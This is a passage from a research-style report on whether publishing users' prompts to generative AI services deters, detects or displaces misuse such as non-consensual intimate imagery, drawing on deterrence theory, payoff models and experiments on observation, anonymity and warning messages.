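# Can making user requests publicly visible deter and detect misuse of generative models?

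## What a publicly visible request is

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, video or sound in response to a user's request. The request, which many services call a prompt, is a typed instruction, sometimes with an uploaded photograph or document. On most services only the user and the company that runs the model can see it, but a few services also show it to other people. Midjourney, a company whose model draws pictures from text, displays users' requests beside the resulting images unless they pay for privacy. On the social network X, people put requests to the chatbot Grok in public posts, and Grok's answers appear underneath.

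Making requests public might curb abuse. Someone who wants a fake nude of a colleague may hesitate to ask for it where others can see, and someone who sees the request may report it. But the same person may switch to a private tool, or may enjoy the attention. No known experiment has randomly assigned users of an AI service to public or private requests, so the evidence has to come from related fields and from services that differ in many ways at once.

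Misuse here means a request for output that breaks the law or the service's rules and can harm someone. Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* forbid sexualised images of children and pictures of real people that could serve to harass or defame them, but they also forbid gore, nudity and images for political campaigns. A bloody battle scene can get a user banned without hurting anyone, and counting it as misuse would overstate the problem. The misuse discussed most often in this debate is non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII). *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) defines it as AI-generated sexualised depictions of a person that someone produces or shares without that person's consent.

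A request is publicly visible if other users, or anyone at all, can see it without the provider's help. A "private" request is hidden only from other users, and the provider can still scan or read it, which is provider-side monitoring. For example, Adobe, which builds image generation into its design software, tells customers that it may review their prompts, uploads and results automatically and manually to prevent abuse.

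A service can make requests publicly visible and also enforce its own rules, as Midjourney does. It blocks some requests automatically, and its guidelines apply even to direct messages, deleted images and images made in its paid private mode. Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), the company may also report suspected unlawful activity to the police and hand over email addresses, usage history and IP addresses. Paying for privacy therefore hides a user's requests from other members but not from the company. If Midjourney's users behave well, the filters and the threat of a ban could explain it as easily as the audience could.

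A company can refuse a request before the model generates an image, and it knows which account sent the request. A stranger can only notice the request and complain about it, but can do so without waiting for the company to take an interest.

### Five features of visibility

Systems that make requests visible differ in who can see a request, whether it is visible by default, whether a name is attached, how soon it appears and how long it stays visible.

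| System | Who can see the request | Default | Name | How soon | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | Other users | Public; privacy costs extra | Display name, possibly a pseudonym | At once in shared chatrooms | Until the user hides or trashes it |
| Grok's replies on X | Anyone who can see the post | Public when the user tags Grok in an open post | Account name | At once | Until the user or X removes it |
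| Meta AI's Discover feed (2025) | Other people using the feed | Private until the user posts | Profile name and picture | When the user posts | Until the user removes it |
| Shared ChatGPT links | Anyone with the link | Private until the user makes a link | None by default | When the user makes the link | Until the user deletes it |
| Shared accounts | Everyone with the password | Visible to all co-users | None, though co-users may guess | At once | Until someone deletes the chat |

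The audience varies in size and in how well it knows the user. Midjourney's audience is large and mostly strangers. According to Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private*, any image may appear on the site's Explore page, even one made in a private server on Discord, a group-chat platform. Clicking the image shows its creator, prompt and settings, according to the company's *Website Overview*.

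A shared account has a small audience that often knows the user well. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people, recruited in Korea, who shared subscriptions to ChatGPT and similar services, and interviewed 36 sharers. In the survey, 92% shared with family, friends or coworkers. A common unwritten rule was not to read one another's chats, but 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted doing so. Two interviewees preferred to share with people they barely knew, one because close friends made them self-conscious. This limited evidence suggests that a few acquaintances can make a user more self-conscious than many strangers would.

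The default determines whose requests end up on view. Midjourney publishes unless the user turns on Stealth mode, which comes only with its Pro and Mega plans. Discover worked the other way round. When Meta (2025) launched the feed inside its Meta AI app, it promised that nothing would appear there unless the user chose to post it. People who know that a request is shameful or illegal will mostly not press the button, so an opt-in feed can look clean without having deterred anyone. (Some people do press it by mistake: TechSpot's *Thousands of private ChatGPT conversations found via Google search after feature mishap* describes one such case.)

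Grok is somewhere between the two. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag the chatbot in a post on X and get a public answer, as heise online reported in *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. They can also open Grok from an icon in X's navigation bar and type there, so users who ask in public have usually chosen to do so over a more private option.

The name attached to a public request need not be a legal name. Midjourney members choose a unique username and a display name, and Midjourney's *Profiles* describes an archive page where other logged-in members can browse everything a person has made in public. Even a pseudonym therefore links a person's requests, so others can see a pattern, such as forty edits of the same woman's photograph, when a single edit might not raise suspicion. Discover posts carried the poster's profile information and picture, according to CPO Magazine.

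Chats in a shared account don't show who wrote them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, forbids account sharing, partly because it says sharing raises the risk of misuse, though it gives no figures. If OpenAI is right, one plausible reason is that users have little to fear from being seen when nobody can prove who typed what.

How quickly a request appears and how long it stays visible matter more for detecting misuse than for deterring it, though they probably matter for both. A request that appears at once gives onlookers a chance to object before a picture spreads. One that stays up lets a researcher or a victim later reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* describes a personal chat link as a snapshot that excludes later messages unless the user updates the link. The link has no expiry date, and deleting it does not remove copies that other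 people have saved.

Public records also become less complete over time. Fontana and colleagues collected 51,477 public conversations in which Grok had made an image, but could no longer retrieve the images for 1,436 of them, nearly 3%. They suspect that users had deleted the images or that X had taken them down. If so, the missing images are unlikely to be a random sample, since users and X have the most reason to remove the worst ones.

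The features can also change while people are using them. In September 2025, a video feed called Vibes replaced Discover, as the news report *Meta AI funnels AI videos from creators into new ‘Vibes’ feed* noted. Meta now tells users that nobody else can see their prompts.

### Deterrence, detection, displacement and chilling

Suppose a student wants a sexualised picture of a classmate, and the image service he uses starts publishing every request with the user's name.

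Deterrence means he gives up the idea because he expects to be caught, punished or shamed. Detection means he makes the request and someone outside the company notices it and can act. For example, a friend of the classmate might report the image. Displacement means he makes the picture anyway, with another tool or in a private setting, for example by running a downloadable model on his own computer or paying for a private mode.

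A chilling effect occurs when visibility discourages people from making requests that break no rule. For example, a user might not ask an embarrassing medical question because others could read it. Song and colleagues found traces of this in shared accounts. Their respondents listed house rules that included not asking overly private questions and deleting any sensitive question afterwards. The survey recorded what people thought the rules were, but did not measure how many questions went unasked.

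Deterrence and displacement look identical from inside the service. Take invented numbers: observers count 1,000 harmful requests a month, the service attaches names, and the count drops to 400. The missing 600 are the sum of three quantities:

*fall in visible misuse = requests given up + requests moved elsewhere + requests disguised*

Only the first term, the people who gave up, is deterrence. If all 600 people gave up, the policy worked very well, but if they all switched to a private tool, the amount of harm is unchanged and outsiders can no longer see it. The third term covers people who stay but word their requests so that onlookers no longer recognise them as misuse. Observers can't work out all three terms from one number, and watching the same public feed for longer does not help.

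Separating the terms requires a second source of information: the company's records of its private mode, traffic to rival tools, or reports from victims, who are harmed wherever the image was made. Each has gaps. The company can count requests that moved to its own private mode but not those that moved to a model on somebody's laptop, and many victims never learn that an image exists.

A rise in visible misuse may mean more abuse, or that more people are looking for it and reporting it. The share of requests that are harmful can also mislead. If embarrassed but law-abiding users leave and abusers stay, the share rises even though nobody is behaving worse.

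### Requests and outputs

A visible request and a visible output carry different information, though people often speak of both as "public AI use." The request shows what the user was after, even when the model refused, while the output may not be what the user wanted. Midjourney acknowledges in its guidelines that innocent prompts sometimes produce indecent pictures, and asks users to delete them. Anyone who saw only such a picture could wrongly blame the user for it.

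Services also publish only the output or only the request. Vibes publishes the finished video but not the prompt, and a ChatGPT user can share a single answer without the conversation that led to it. When a user shares a scheduled task (a standing instruction that ChatGPT carries out at set times), the link includes the full instructions but, according to OpenAI, none of the earlier results.

Spotting misuse often requires seeing a request in context. "Make it shorter" looks ordinary until one sees that it refers to the skirt in a stranger's photograph. Fontana and colleagues therefore kept each user's request to Grok together with Grok's reply and the earlier post, if there was one. They then had a vision-language model, which reads both text and images, judge separately whether the user had asked for NSII and whether Grok had complied. Their main estimate, that about 3% of the image conversations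 ended in NSII, excludes requests that Grok refused.

Publishing a request also does different harm from publishing its output. A published request exposes the person who made it, and also the target if it names her. Publishing the output shows the image to an audience, which is a large part of the injury. Fontana and colleagues describe four steps that making NSII used to take: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the picture in private, and posting it somewhere. On X, asking, generating and posting became one public act. That visibility may help a bystander detect the abuse, but only after the image has been published. A service could in principle publish requests and withhold the images, but evidence from X or Midjourney, which show both, does not transfer directly to such a design.

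### The claim to be tested

In August 2022, James Vincent interviewed Midjourney's founder, David Holz, for The Verge's *‘An engine for the imagination’* and asked whether the service's openness helped to keep it safe. Holz said that when you put people's names on all their pictures, "they're much more regimented in how they use it", and that this helped a lot.

Holz had seen more public requests than almost anyone. At the time, roughly a million people belonged to Midjourney's Discord community, and new users made all their free images in public chatrooms. But he gave no numbers and no comparison with users whose names were hidden, and he had an obvious interest in the answer. Midjourney was also banning words connected with gore at the time, so names were not the only restraint on users. His claim is also about names, so it would not automatically extend to a service that published requests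 anonymously.

"Regimented" is also an odd word for the purpose. It applies equally well to a user who drops a plan to humiliate somebody and to the chilling effect on a user who stops trying strange, harmless ideas because a million people might see them.

Holz then described an exception. He said some people had paid for privacy, spent a month trying to make the most horrifying images they could, and then tried to publish them on Twitter (now X).

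## How visibility could reduce misuse, move it or encourage it

The people in Holz's exception wanted privacy while they made their images and an audience once they had finished. So an audience can harm or benefit a user, and he may be able to choose when he has one. Economists and criminologists have theories about each of these possibilities. They didn't develop them with prompts in mind, so the theories can show how visibility might change a user's choice, but not by how much.

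### The risk of getting caught

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than he could get by spending his time and money on something else. Offenders, on this view, have much the same motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Suppose an offence is worth Y to someone, the punishment costs him f, and the probability of conviction is p. His expected utility is

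*EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

where U converts gains and losses into satisfaction. Y includes "psychic" income as well as money, so the formula fits a man who wants a fake nude of his ex-girlfriend as well as it fits a thief. If he simply goes by averages, the expression reduces to Y − pf, the gain minus the expected punishment.

For such a person, a 10% chance of losing 40 deters as much as a 40% chance of losing 10. Real offenders don't seem to behave that way. Becker wrote that judges commonly thought the probability of punishment mattered more than its size, and that none of the prominent theories explained why.

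Later research mostly supports the judges. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. In Florida, penalties jump when an offender turns 18, but a study of individual crime histories found almost no drop in offending at that birthday. By contrast, when researchers roughly doubled police patrols at some high-crime spots in a randomised experiment, crime calls there fell by 6% to 13%.

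Part of the reason may be that people fear more than legal punishment. An arrest can bring censure from friends and family and a loss of social standing, whatever a court later decides, and Nagin thinks these informal consequences may be far worse than the legal penalties. This part of deterrence theory applies best to public requests, because an onlooker who has no power to fine a user can still send a screenshot to the user's employer.

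Nagin stresses that the certainty of punishment is the product of several probabilities. For a public request to lead to a sanction, somebody has to see it, recognise it as abuse, work out who made it and act on it. If each step has an even chance of happening once the previous one has, the user faces a sanction about 6% of the time. A bigger audience mainly raises the chance that somebody sees the request, and does little to identify a user behind a pseudonym.

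The last step, imposing a consequence, also matters, though the consequence may not need to be harsh. In one experiment that Nagin describes, people with overdue court fines paid them when they faced an imminent threat of jail, even for a short stay. If onlookers notice every abusive request but nothing ever happens to the people who make them, users will presumably learn that there is no penalty.

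Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, holds that a predatory crime happens when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is around. The guardian can be an ordinary onlooker, such as a neighbour at a window. Nagin similarly argues that police deter mainly as "sentinels" whose presence stops a crime from starting. After German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on who is in the street, changed less.

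Publishing requests creates many potential guardians against misuse, but it isn't clear that they can prevent it. A passer-by can interrupt a robbery, but people on X often see a request only after Grok has posted the image. By then, they can only make it riskier to request another.

Deterred offenders do not necessarily move elsewhere. Nagin reports that in nine evaluations of concentrated policing, researchers found no evidence that much crime moved to the surrounding area, and in some places crime fell there too. However, this finding concerns nearby streets. A drug dealer may depend on customers who know his corner, whereas a downloadable image model works the same anywhere, so its misuse may move more easily.

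Becker suggested a kind of displacement that looks more like the AI case, in which people may use cash for illegal activity because it leaves no record. He thought this could explain why Americans' cash holdings rose from 5% of consumer spending in 1929 to 8% in 1965, despite the spread of credit. This is a guess from one trend, but the reasoning applies directly to a user choosing between a public feed and a private tool.

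### Reputation and imitation

In *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model the informal side of deterrence. People in their model care about what others infer from their actions, and a visibility factor, x, multiplies this concern. Visibility covers the chance that somebody observes the action, how many people hear about it and how long the record lasts. So x is higher for a named post that stays up for years than for an anonymous one that disappears the next day.

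Making conduct more visible generally makes people behave better, but with diminishing returns. Some people care more about their image than others, so once everyone's conduct is visible, observers begin to suspect that good behaviour is only for show and give it less credit. In one version of the model, when visibility is already high, the benefit grows only with its cube root, so making conduct eight times as visible only doubles the benefit.

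Shame also depends on what everyone else is doing. In a newer model, Bénabou and Tirole (2025), in *Laws and Norms*, define the social pressure to behave well as

*pressure = m × (average decency of those who comply − average decency of those who don't)*

where m measures how closely people watch and how much they care about esteem. Take ten people with decency scores of 0, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 10. If only the person scoring 0 makes abusive requests, the gap between the two averages is 5.6. If the five lowest scorers do it, the gap shrinks to 2.4, because an abusive request no longer marks someone out as unusually bad. With most people near the middle of the scale, as here, the pressure is weakest when compliance and violation are both common.

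So a public feed can weaken the shame it relies on if it shows users that abuse is common. The German sociologist Heinrich Popitz made a similar argument in 1968. As Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut summarise it in *„The Preventive Effect of Ignorance“ on the Compliance with Social Norms*, people underestimate how often others break the rules, and this ignorance helps to sustain the rules. If people learned about all the tax evasion, fare dodging and adultery, the norms against them might erode.

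The same researchers tested part of this idea in a laboratory. In *Lifting the veil of ignorance* (Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut, 2015), 466 people threw a die, reported the number and collected a payment that depended on the report. Nobody could identify a liar, so fear of punishment played no role. On a later throw, people who had learned about others' lying lied more than people who had not. In *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues used a donation game where participants could give money or take it, and found that people were less likely to follow the norm after seeing others break it. Many people who would overstate a die roll would never consider generating a nude image of a classmate, but the experiments show that misconduct can spread even when it carried no risk of punishment to begin with.

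A weakened norm can also take a long time to recover. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study of local taxes in England and Wales, which about 97% of people originally paid. An unpopular poll tax, in force from 1990 to 1993, pushed evasion to about 15%, and evasion was still above its old level in 2009. Anger at the tax started the evasion, not the sight of other evaders, so the case is evidence only of how long the damage can last.

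Public requests can teach people how to misuse a model as well as set an example. Midjourney's visible prompts are useful both to people learning to write image prompts and to people looking for wording that gets past a filter. The die experiment doesn't show how much this kind of learning matters, because misreporting a die roll takes no skill. How much abusers learn from one another's visible prompts is an open question, though one successful prompt could in principle serve thousands of people.

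### Approval from the audience

Visibility could encourage misuse among people whose peers admire it. Silverman (2004), in *Street Crime and Street Culture*, models a neighbourhood where a violent reputation has social benefits. In the model, some people who gain nothing directly from crime commit it for the reputation. Similarly, a teenager with no particular interest in a fake nude might request one to make his friends in a group chat laugh.

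The communication researcher Joseph Walther argues that people post hateful messages online mainly to win praise from like-minded readers, and that hurting the target is secondary. If this social approval theory is right, "likes" on a hateful post should lead its author to post more hate.

Studies conflict on whether social approval encourages toxic posts. *Social approval and network homophily as motivators of online toxicity* (Jiang, Luceri and colleagues, 2024) found that users became more toxic after receiving approval, especially retweets, and less toxic when they got less approval than expected. But *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025) analysed 110 million posts from Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with American conservatives, and found that upvotes on a hateful post did not predict more hate in the user's next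 post or over periods from a week to six months. *How social responses to online hate messages affect hatefulness* (Yang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) found that on Gab, another network hospitable to hate, likes preceded a short-term fall in toxicity, while dislikes preceded a rise that lasted three months.

These studies don't refute the idea of audience reward, because they test the narrower question of whether an extra like changes what somebody posts next. A user may post only because he has an audience and still not care whether eleven or twelve people approve. Users of Parler and Gab may also have taken approval for granted. The result for dislikes is more worrying for anyone who hopes that onlookers will shame abusers into stopping. All three studies are observational, so the dislikes may not have caused the rise, but some people may enjoy outraging strangers.

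### A model of the choice

A simple model can combine these forces. Suppose a service makes everyone's requests public. A user who wants to make a harmful request then has three options.

| Option | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Make the request in public | b + r − ps |
| Switch to a private tool | b − c |
| Give up | 0 |

Here b is what he gains from the output itself, and r is the reward he gets from the audience. p is the probability that the audience's reaction leads to a sanction, and s is how much that sanction would hurt him, so the expected sanction is ps. The burden of switching, c, covers money, effort, worse pictures and any risk of getting caught elsewhere. He picks whichever option leaves him best off.

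In an illustrative case, 1,000 such people have values of b spread evenly from 0 to 10, with 100 people in each unit, and ps is 4. Before the service made requests visible, all 1,000 would have gone ahead. Nobody has measured the real numbers.

| Audience reward (r) | Switching cost (c) | Give up | Stay public | Go private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 200 | 0 | 800 |
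| 3 | 6 | 100 | 900 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 for half, 6 for half | 300 | 300 | 400 |

In the first row, asking in public costs 4 and switching costs 6, so nobody switches. The 400 people who value the output at less than 4 are deterred, and the other 600 continue where outsiders can see them.

In the second row, the private tool is easy to switch to. Only the 200 people who value the output at less than 2 give up, and everyone else switches. The public feed then shows no misuse, and the company could claim to have eliminated it, although 80% of the misuse continues on the private tool.

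In the third row, the private tool is expensive again, but asking in public earns an audience reward of 3. The reward lowers the net cost of asking in public to 1, so only 100 people give up.

More generally, the number who give up is 100 times the smaller of ps − r and c, as long as that is between 0 and 10. **The difficulty of switching, c, therefore limits how much misuse visibility can deter.** If c is 2, doubling the expected sanction from 4 to 8 leaves the number who give up at 200. Making private tools harder to get would deter more people.

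If the reward from an audience (r) exceeds the expected sanction (ps), visibility attracts misuse. With a reward of 5 and an expected sanction of 4, each user gains 1 from having an audience. All 1,000 people stay, and they are joined by others who would not have misused the model in private because the output alone was not worth the trouble. These newcomers are Silverman's recruits, who have no direct interest in the offence.

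Real users differ in c and r. Some have a powerful computer and know how to run a model on it, while others have only a phone. Some have friends who would be appalled by misuse, while others have friends who would encourage it. In the last row of the table, half the users can switch easily and half can't. Visible misuse falls by 70%, but total misuse falls by only 30%.

People who plan to misuse the service often are more likely to switch to a private tool, because setting one up is mostly a one-time effort, while every public request risks exposure. If each person in the first row wanted ten images of equal value and bore the switching cost of 6 only once, that cost would be 0.6 per image. Only 60 people would give up, and the other 940 would switch. Visibility should therefore reduce misuse most among people acting on impulse and least among committed abusers, who probably do a large share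 of the harm.

The model leaves out two other ways to hide a request from an audience. A user can disguise it, which works like a private tool that is very easy to switch to. Or, like the people Holz described, he can make only the finished images public. He then gets the audience reward without exposing his request, though posting the images carries its own risks.

The sanction s can also change over time. If abuse becomes common enough to look normal, s falls, fewer people give up, and abuse becomes more common still. If onlookers react strongly to the first few cases, s can instead rise, leading more people to give up and making abuse increasingly rare.

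### Lawful but embarrassing requests

People may judge a user for a request that the terms of service allow. For example, a man who wants to ask a chatbot how to tell his family that he is gay breaks no rule, but he faces some probability p that a relative sees the question, and a harm s if that happens. His options and payoffs are the same as before, and r is probably zero. If ps is 3 and the burden of switching is 6, then 300 of every 1,000 people in his position give up. This chilling effect comes from the same calculation as deterrence.

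If the burden of using a private tool is only 2, the number who give up falls to 200 and the other 800 switch. They still get their answers, but with more expense or trouble. A person with a single awkward question has less reason to set up a private tool than someone planning to make fifty fake nudes.

There may also be far more lawful users than abusers. Suppose there are 10,000 lawful but embarrassing requests for every 1,000 harmful ones, and that lawful users face an expected cost of 1, a quarter of what abusers face. With switching costs of 6, visibility then stops 400 harmful requests and 1,000 lawful ones. The policy could still be worthwhile, because a fake nude usually does much more damage than a lawful question going unasked. But a company that counted only harmful requests would miss 1,000 of the 1,400 requests that visibility stopped.

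Some people doubt that this is a loss. Ali and Bénabou (2017), in *Image Versus Information*, quote Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, who said in 2009 that if you want to keep something secret, "maybe you shouldn't be doing it in the first place." They reply that publicity is cheap and powerful but blunt. Nobody can set its severity in advance, because that depends on how many people react and how angrily. Communities have also often shamed people for conduct they later accepted, including homosexuality and single motherhood.

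Ali and Bénabou also argue that when people fear stigma, their behaviour reveals less about what they value, so lawmakers take longer to notice that a rule is out of date. An AI company that decides what to allow by watching what users ask for in public could be similarly slow to notice that its rules are out of date.

### Predictions

Evidence from experiments, laws and existing services can test the following predictions:

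1. Visibility reduces misuse more when users think that somebody will recognise the abuse, identify them and act. Attaching names should therefore do more than publishing requests anonymously, and a large but passive audience should do little.
2. Where private tools are cheap, visible misuse falls much more than total misuse, and private use rises.
3. Where the audience approves of abuse, visibility fails to reduce it or even increases it, and draws in people who would not have made the same request alone.
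4. Occasional abusers give up more often than repeat abusers, who switch or disguise their requests.
5. Misuse spreads when users see others get away with it, and slows when they see a prompt and credible response.
6. Lawful but sensitive requests fall too, especially when family, friends or colleagues might see them. If they don't fall, the chilling effect is weaker than the model implies.

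## Experiments with people who are watched, named or warned

People who make requests on a public service may feel watched, have their names displayed and fear punishment all at once. Experimenters can vary one of these factors at a time and assign it at random, so a difference in behavior between the groups is probably due to that factor. The participants in these experiments were playing economic games, arguing in chat windows or looking for pornography. None was asking a model for a picture, so the results apply to AI only by analogy.

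### Pictures of eyes and real onlookers

The mildest way to make people feel watched is to put up a picture of eyes. In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect* (2022), the behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle describes doing this in a coffee room where people paid for drinks through an honesty box. They paid substantially more when the picture showed eyes instead of flowers. The usual explanation is that people respond to eyes automatically, even when they know a picture can't see them.

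Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, reached different conclusions about pictures of eyes. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) examined gifts to charity and the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to share with another. According to Northover's summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, people who saw eyes did not give significantly more across 26 experiments with 2,732 people, and they were no more likely to give anything across 27 experiments with 19,512 people.

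Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?*, examined bad behaviour instead, including littering, lying and bribery. Across 15 experiments, they reported that watching eyes reduced the odds of such behaviour by 35%. The number of people who misbehave falls by less than that. If 40 of every 100 people would have dropped litter, a 35% fall in the odds means about 30 still do.

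The figure also depends on which experiments are included. It comes from 12 of the 15, leaving out three because their posters carried written messages as well as eyes. When Dear and colleagues added those three, they found a reduction of only 12% using a method that gives large studies most of the weight, mainly because a big trial of posters against dog fouling had found slightly more fouling near the eyes. They still found a 35% reduction using a method that spreads the weight more evenly.

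Dear and colleagues think the two meta-analyses differ because generosity has a mixed effect on a person's reputation, while getting caught cheating nearly always harms it. Nettle's explanation is that people in a laboratory game already know a researcher will look at their choices, whereas people in a coffee room don't suspect an experiment. A picture therefore adds little in the laboratory, where most people behave well anyway.

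The individual results that Dear and colleagues list fit Nettle's explanation somewhat better. Four of the five littering experiments found a clear effect, and the littering mostly took place where people were going about their day. None of the four dishonesty experiments found one, although lying damages a reputation at least as much as littering does. Nine experiments are too few to settle the question, but they give little reason to expect that an eye icon beside a prompt box would stop many abusers.

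Real onlookers seem to matter more than pictures. Bateson, Robinson and colleagues (2015), in *Watching eyes on potential litter can reduce littering*, attached leaflets to parked bicycles and watched what the owners did with them. Printing eyes on the leaflet cut the odds of littering by 68% to 78%, while having other people nearby went with odds 75% to 96% lower. (Busy places may differ from empty ones in other ways, so the second comparison is weaker evidence.)

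Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, pooled 117 papers on all kinds of observation and found a correlation of 0.14 between being observed and behaving helpfully or generously. Observation therefore accounts for about 2% of the variation in behaviour (0.14 squared). The effect was larger when an observer was present than when people only had a sense of being watched. It was smaller in field and online studies than in the laboratory, which is discouraging for its use on a website.

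Real observation can also fail to change behaviour in a laboratory. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021) made some participants' choices public in an experiment with 355 people, reported in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*. Those participants felt more observed but gave no more money than the others.

### Names and eye contact

Holz credited names with making Midjourney's users behave. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak's *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* (2012) is the experiment that comes closest to testing names on their own. They put 142 Israeli students into random pairs and asked each pair to agree on a solution to a dilemma by online chat. Some students exchanged identifying details and others stayed anonymous. Some could see their partner through a webcam, and some had to keep eye contact using a camera mounted on the screen. The researchers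 tested every combination of these three conditions, which made eight groups.

The researchers then measured hostility, using the students' own reports, experts' ratings of the transcripts and an analysis of the text. Eye contact made a significant difference by itself, but anonymity did not. Moyer reports in *Eye Contact Quells Online Hostility* that students were twice as likely to be hostile when their eyes were hidden. Anonymity did interact with eye contact, so its effect may depend on whether people can look at each other.

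This is weak evidence against the idea that a name alone restrains people. Each of the eight groups contained only about nine pairs, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of names. The students also identified themselves to only one stranger, who had no power over them, whereas a Midjourney user who posts under his own name can lose his account, and an employer may find the picture years later. In terms of the payoff model, the experiment varied whether people were named but left the sanction close to zero.

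Earlier research on names is no clearer. Lapidot-Lefler and Barak cite one experiment in which anonymous internet users were more hostile than people talking face to face, and another in which people who had disclosed a name or address were more hostile than anonymous ones. Perhaps some people want credit for their insults, which would fit the theory of audience reward.

A public feed has no eye contact either, so a man who asks for a fake nude of a colleague doesn't have to look at her, even if his name appears above the request.

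### Warnings about the law

Experiments with warnings study behavior closer to the misuse of generative models. In *Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (2021), Prichard, Wortley and colleagues set up a working fitness website for men and placed a fake advertisement on it for "barely legal" pornography, which they used as a lawful stand-in for sexual images of children. They randomly divided 419 people who tried to reach the pornography into five groups. Among those who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with 50% of those who first saw a message about police monitoring or criminal law.

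The same team then tested something closer to NSII in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022). They advertised free pornography in exchange for uploading a sexual picture of a woman. Two groups saw a warning, endorsed by Australia's online safety regulator, that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. One of these groups also saw a short cartoon of a man uploading a picture and getting arrested.

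| Group | Clicked the advert | Reached the site's front page | Tried to enter | Tried to enter, as a share of those who clicked | Tried to enter, as a share of those who reached the front page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 102 | 96 | 61 | 60% | 64% |
| Text warning | 177 | 98 | 76 | 43% | 78% |
| Text and cartoon | 249 | 117 | 94 | 38% | 80% |

The warnings cut attempts to enter by about a third. The difference between the text and the cartoon was small enough to be chance.

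In the last column, people who carried on past a warning were more likely to try to enter than people who had never seen one. The warning probably turned away those who were only curious and left the more determined, as the payoff model predicts for occasional and committed abusers. This evidence is only suggestive, because visitors chose for themselves whether to carry on.

Fear of the law may not be what made people turn back. A full-screen warning also interrupts people and makes them click again, and this trial had no group that saw a neutral message, which would have tested the effect of the interruption alone. In the earlier trial, people who read about police monitoring were no more likely to turn back than people who read only that the material might be illegal, although groups of 81 and 99 people are too small to rule out a modest difference. The team later randomised 474 men in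 *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*. In *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026), Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues report that messages offering confidential help turned away about as many people as threats did.

People who break into computers seem harder to discourage. For *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues left computers open to attack and showed a random share of the intruders a banner that threatened legal penalties. The banner shortened their visits but did not make them leave at once or break in less often. People who go to the trouble of breaking in may have already discounted the risk.

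### Warnings to people searching for illegal material

Researchers have also studied people who were looking for sexual images of children. Google has shown a warning for such searches since 2013. In February 2025 it changed the message in several countries, shifting the emphasis from how to report the material towards the consequences of seeking it and where to get help. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026) compared nine countries that got the new message with five that had no warning, before and after the change. They estimate that the new wording reduced the share of sessions with a repeat search by 3.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

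The sample included more than a million sessions, but Google did not assign countries at random, and several of the researchers work there. One of their checks, which compared languages within the same country, failed because the groups' trends already differed before the change. The estimate also measures the effect of a better warning relative to an older one, so the effect of having any warning at all could be much larger.

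The pornography site Pornhub showed a warning and a chatbot to 2.8 million British users who had searched for sexual material involving children. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that 82% of them did not search for it again in the same session. Some of them would have stopped anyway, and we can't tell how many from the 82% figure.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues ran their own experiment on Ahmia, a search engine for the Tor network. Tor hides its users' identities and locations, so a threat to trace someone's computer is not very credible there. Over 140 days, more than three million searches triggered a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. The researchers rotated eight persuasive messages and a neutral one daily, and on every tenth day they assigned messages at random. All eight persuasive messages drew more clicks than the neutral one, and the most effective was about harm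 to children, not arrest.

The share of warnings that led to a click on a help resource rose from 8.73% before the campaign to 15.67% during it. The researchers had also redesigned the page to put the self-help link first, so the increase can't be attributed to the wording alone. Nor does a click on the link show that the person stopped searching. *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by Protect Children, the Finnish charity that took part in the trial, includes a survey of more than 6,000 people who had searched for this material. Three in four of those who had seen a warning said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. This result is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and reflecting takes no effort and is easy to claim.

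**None of these warnings told people that other users would see what they did.** They mentioned the law, the police, the victims or a source of help. A company can show all of them, along with a notice that its staff review requests, on a service that hides requests from other users. So the trials are good evidence for warning people when they ask for something abusive, but they don't show that publishing the request would add anything. The evidence on that question comes from research on onlookers and names, which is much weaker and more mixed.

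### Rules and bad examples

Users of a public feed can see other people's requests as well as have their own seen. In the die-rolling experiment, people lied more after learning that others had lied, and something similar happens in online arguments.

In *Anyone Can Become a Troll* (2017), Justin Cheng and colleagues recruited 667 people to take a quiz and then comment on a news article. The quiz was either easy or frustratingly hard, to put people in a good or bad mood, and the existing comments under the article were either civil or abusive. After the easy quiz, 35% of people's comments were trolling (abusive or disruptive) when the existing comments were civil, and 47% were when the existing comments were abusive. After the hard quiz, the figures were 49% and 68%.

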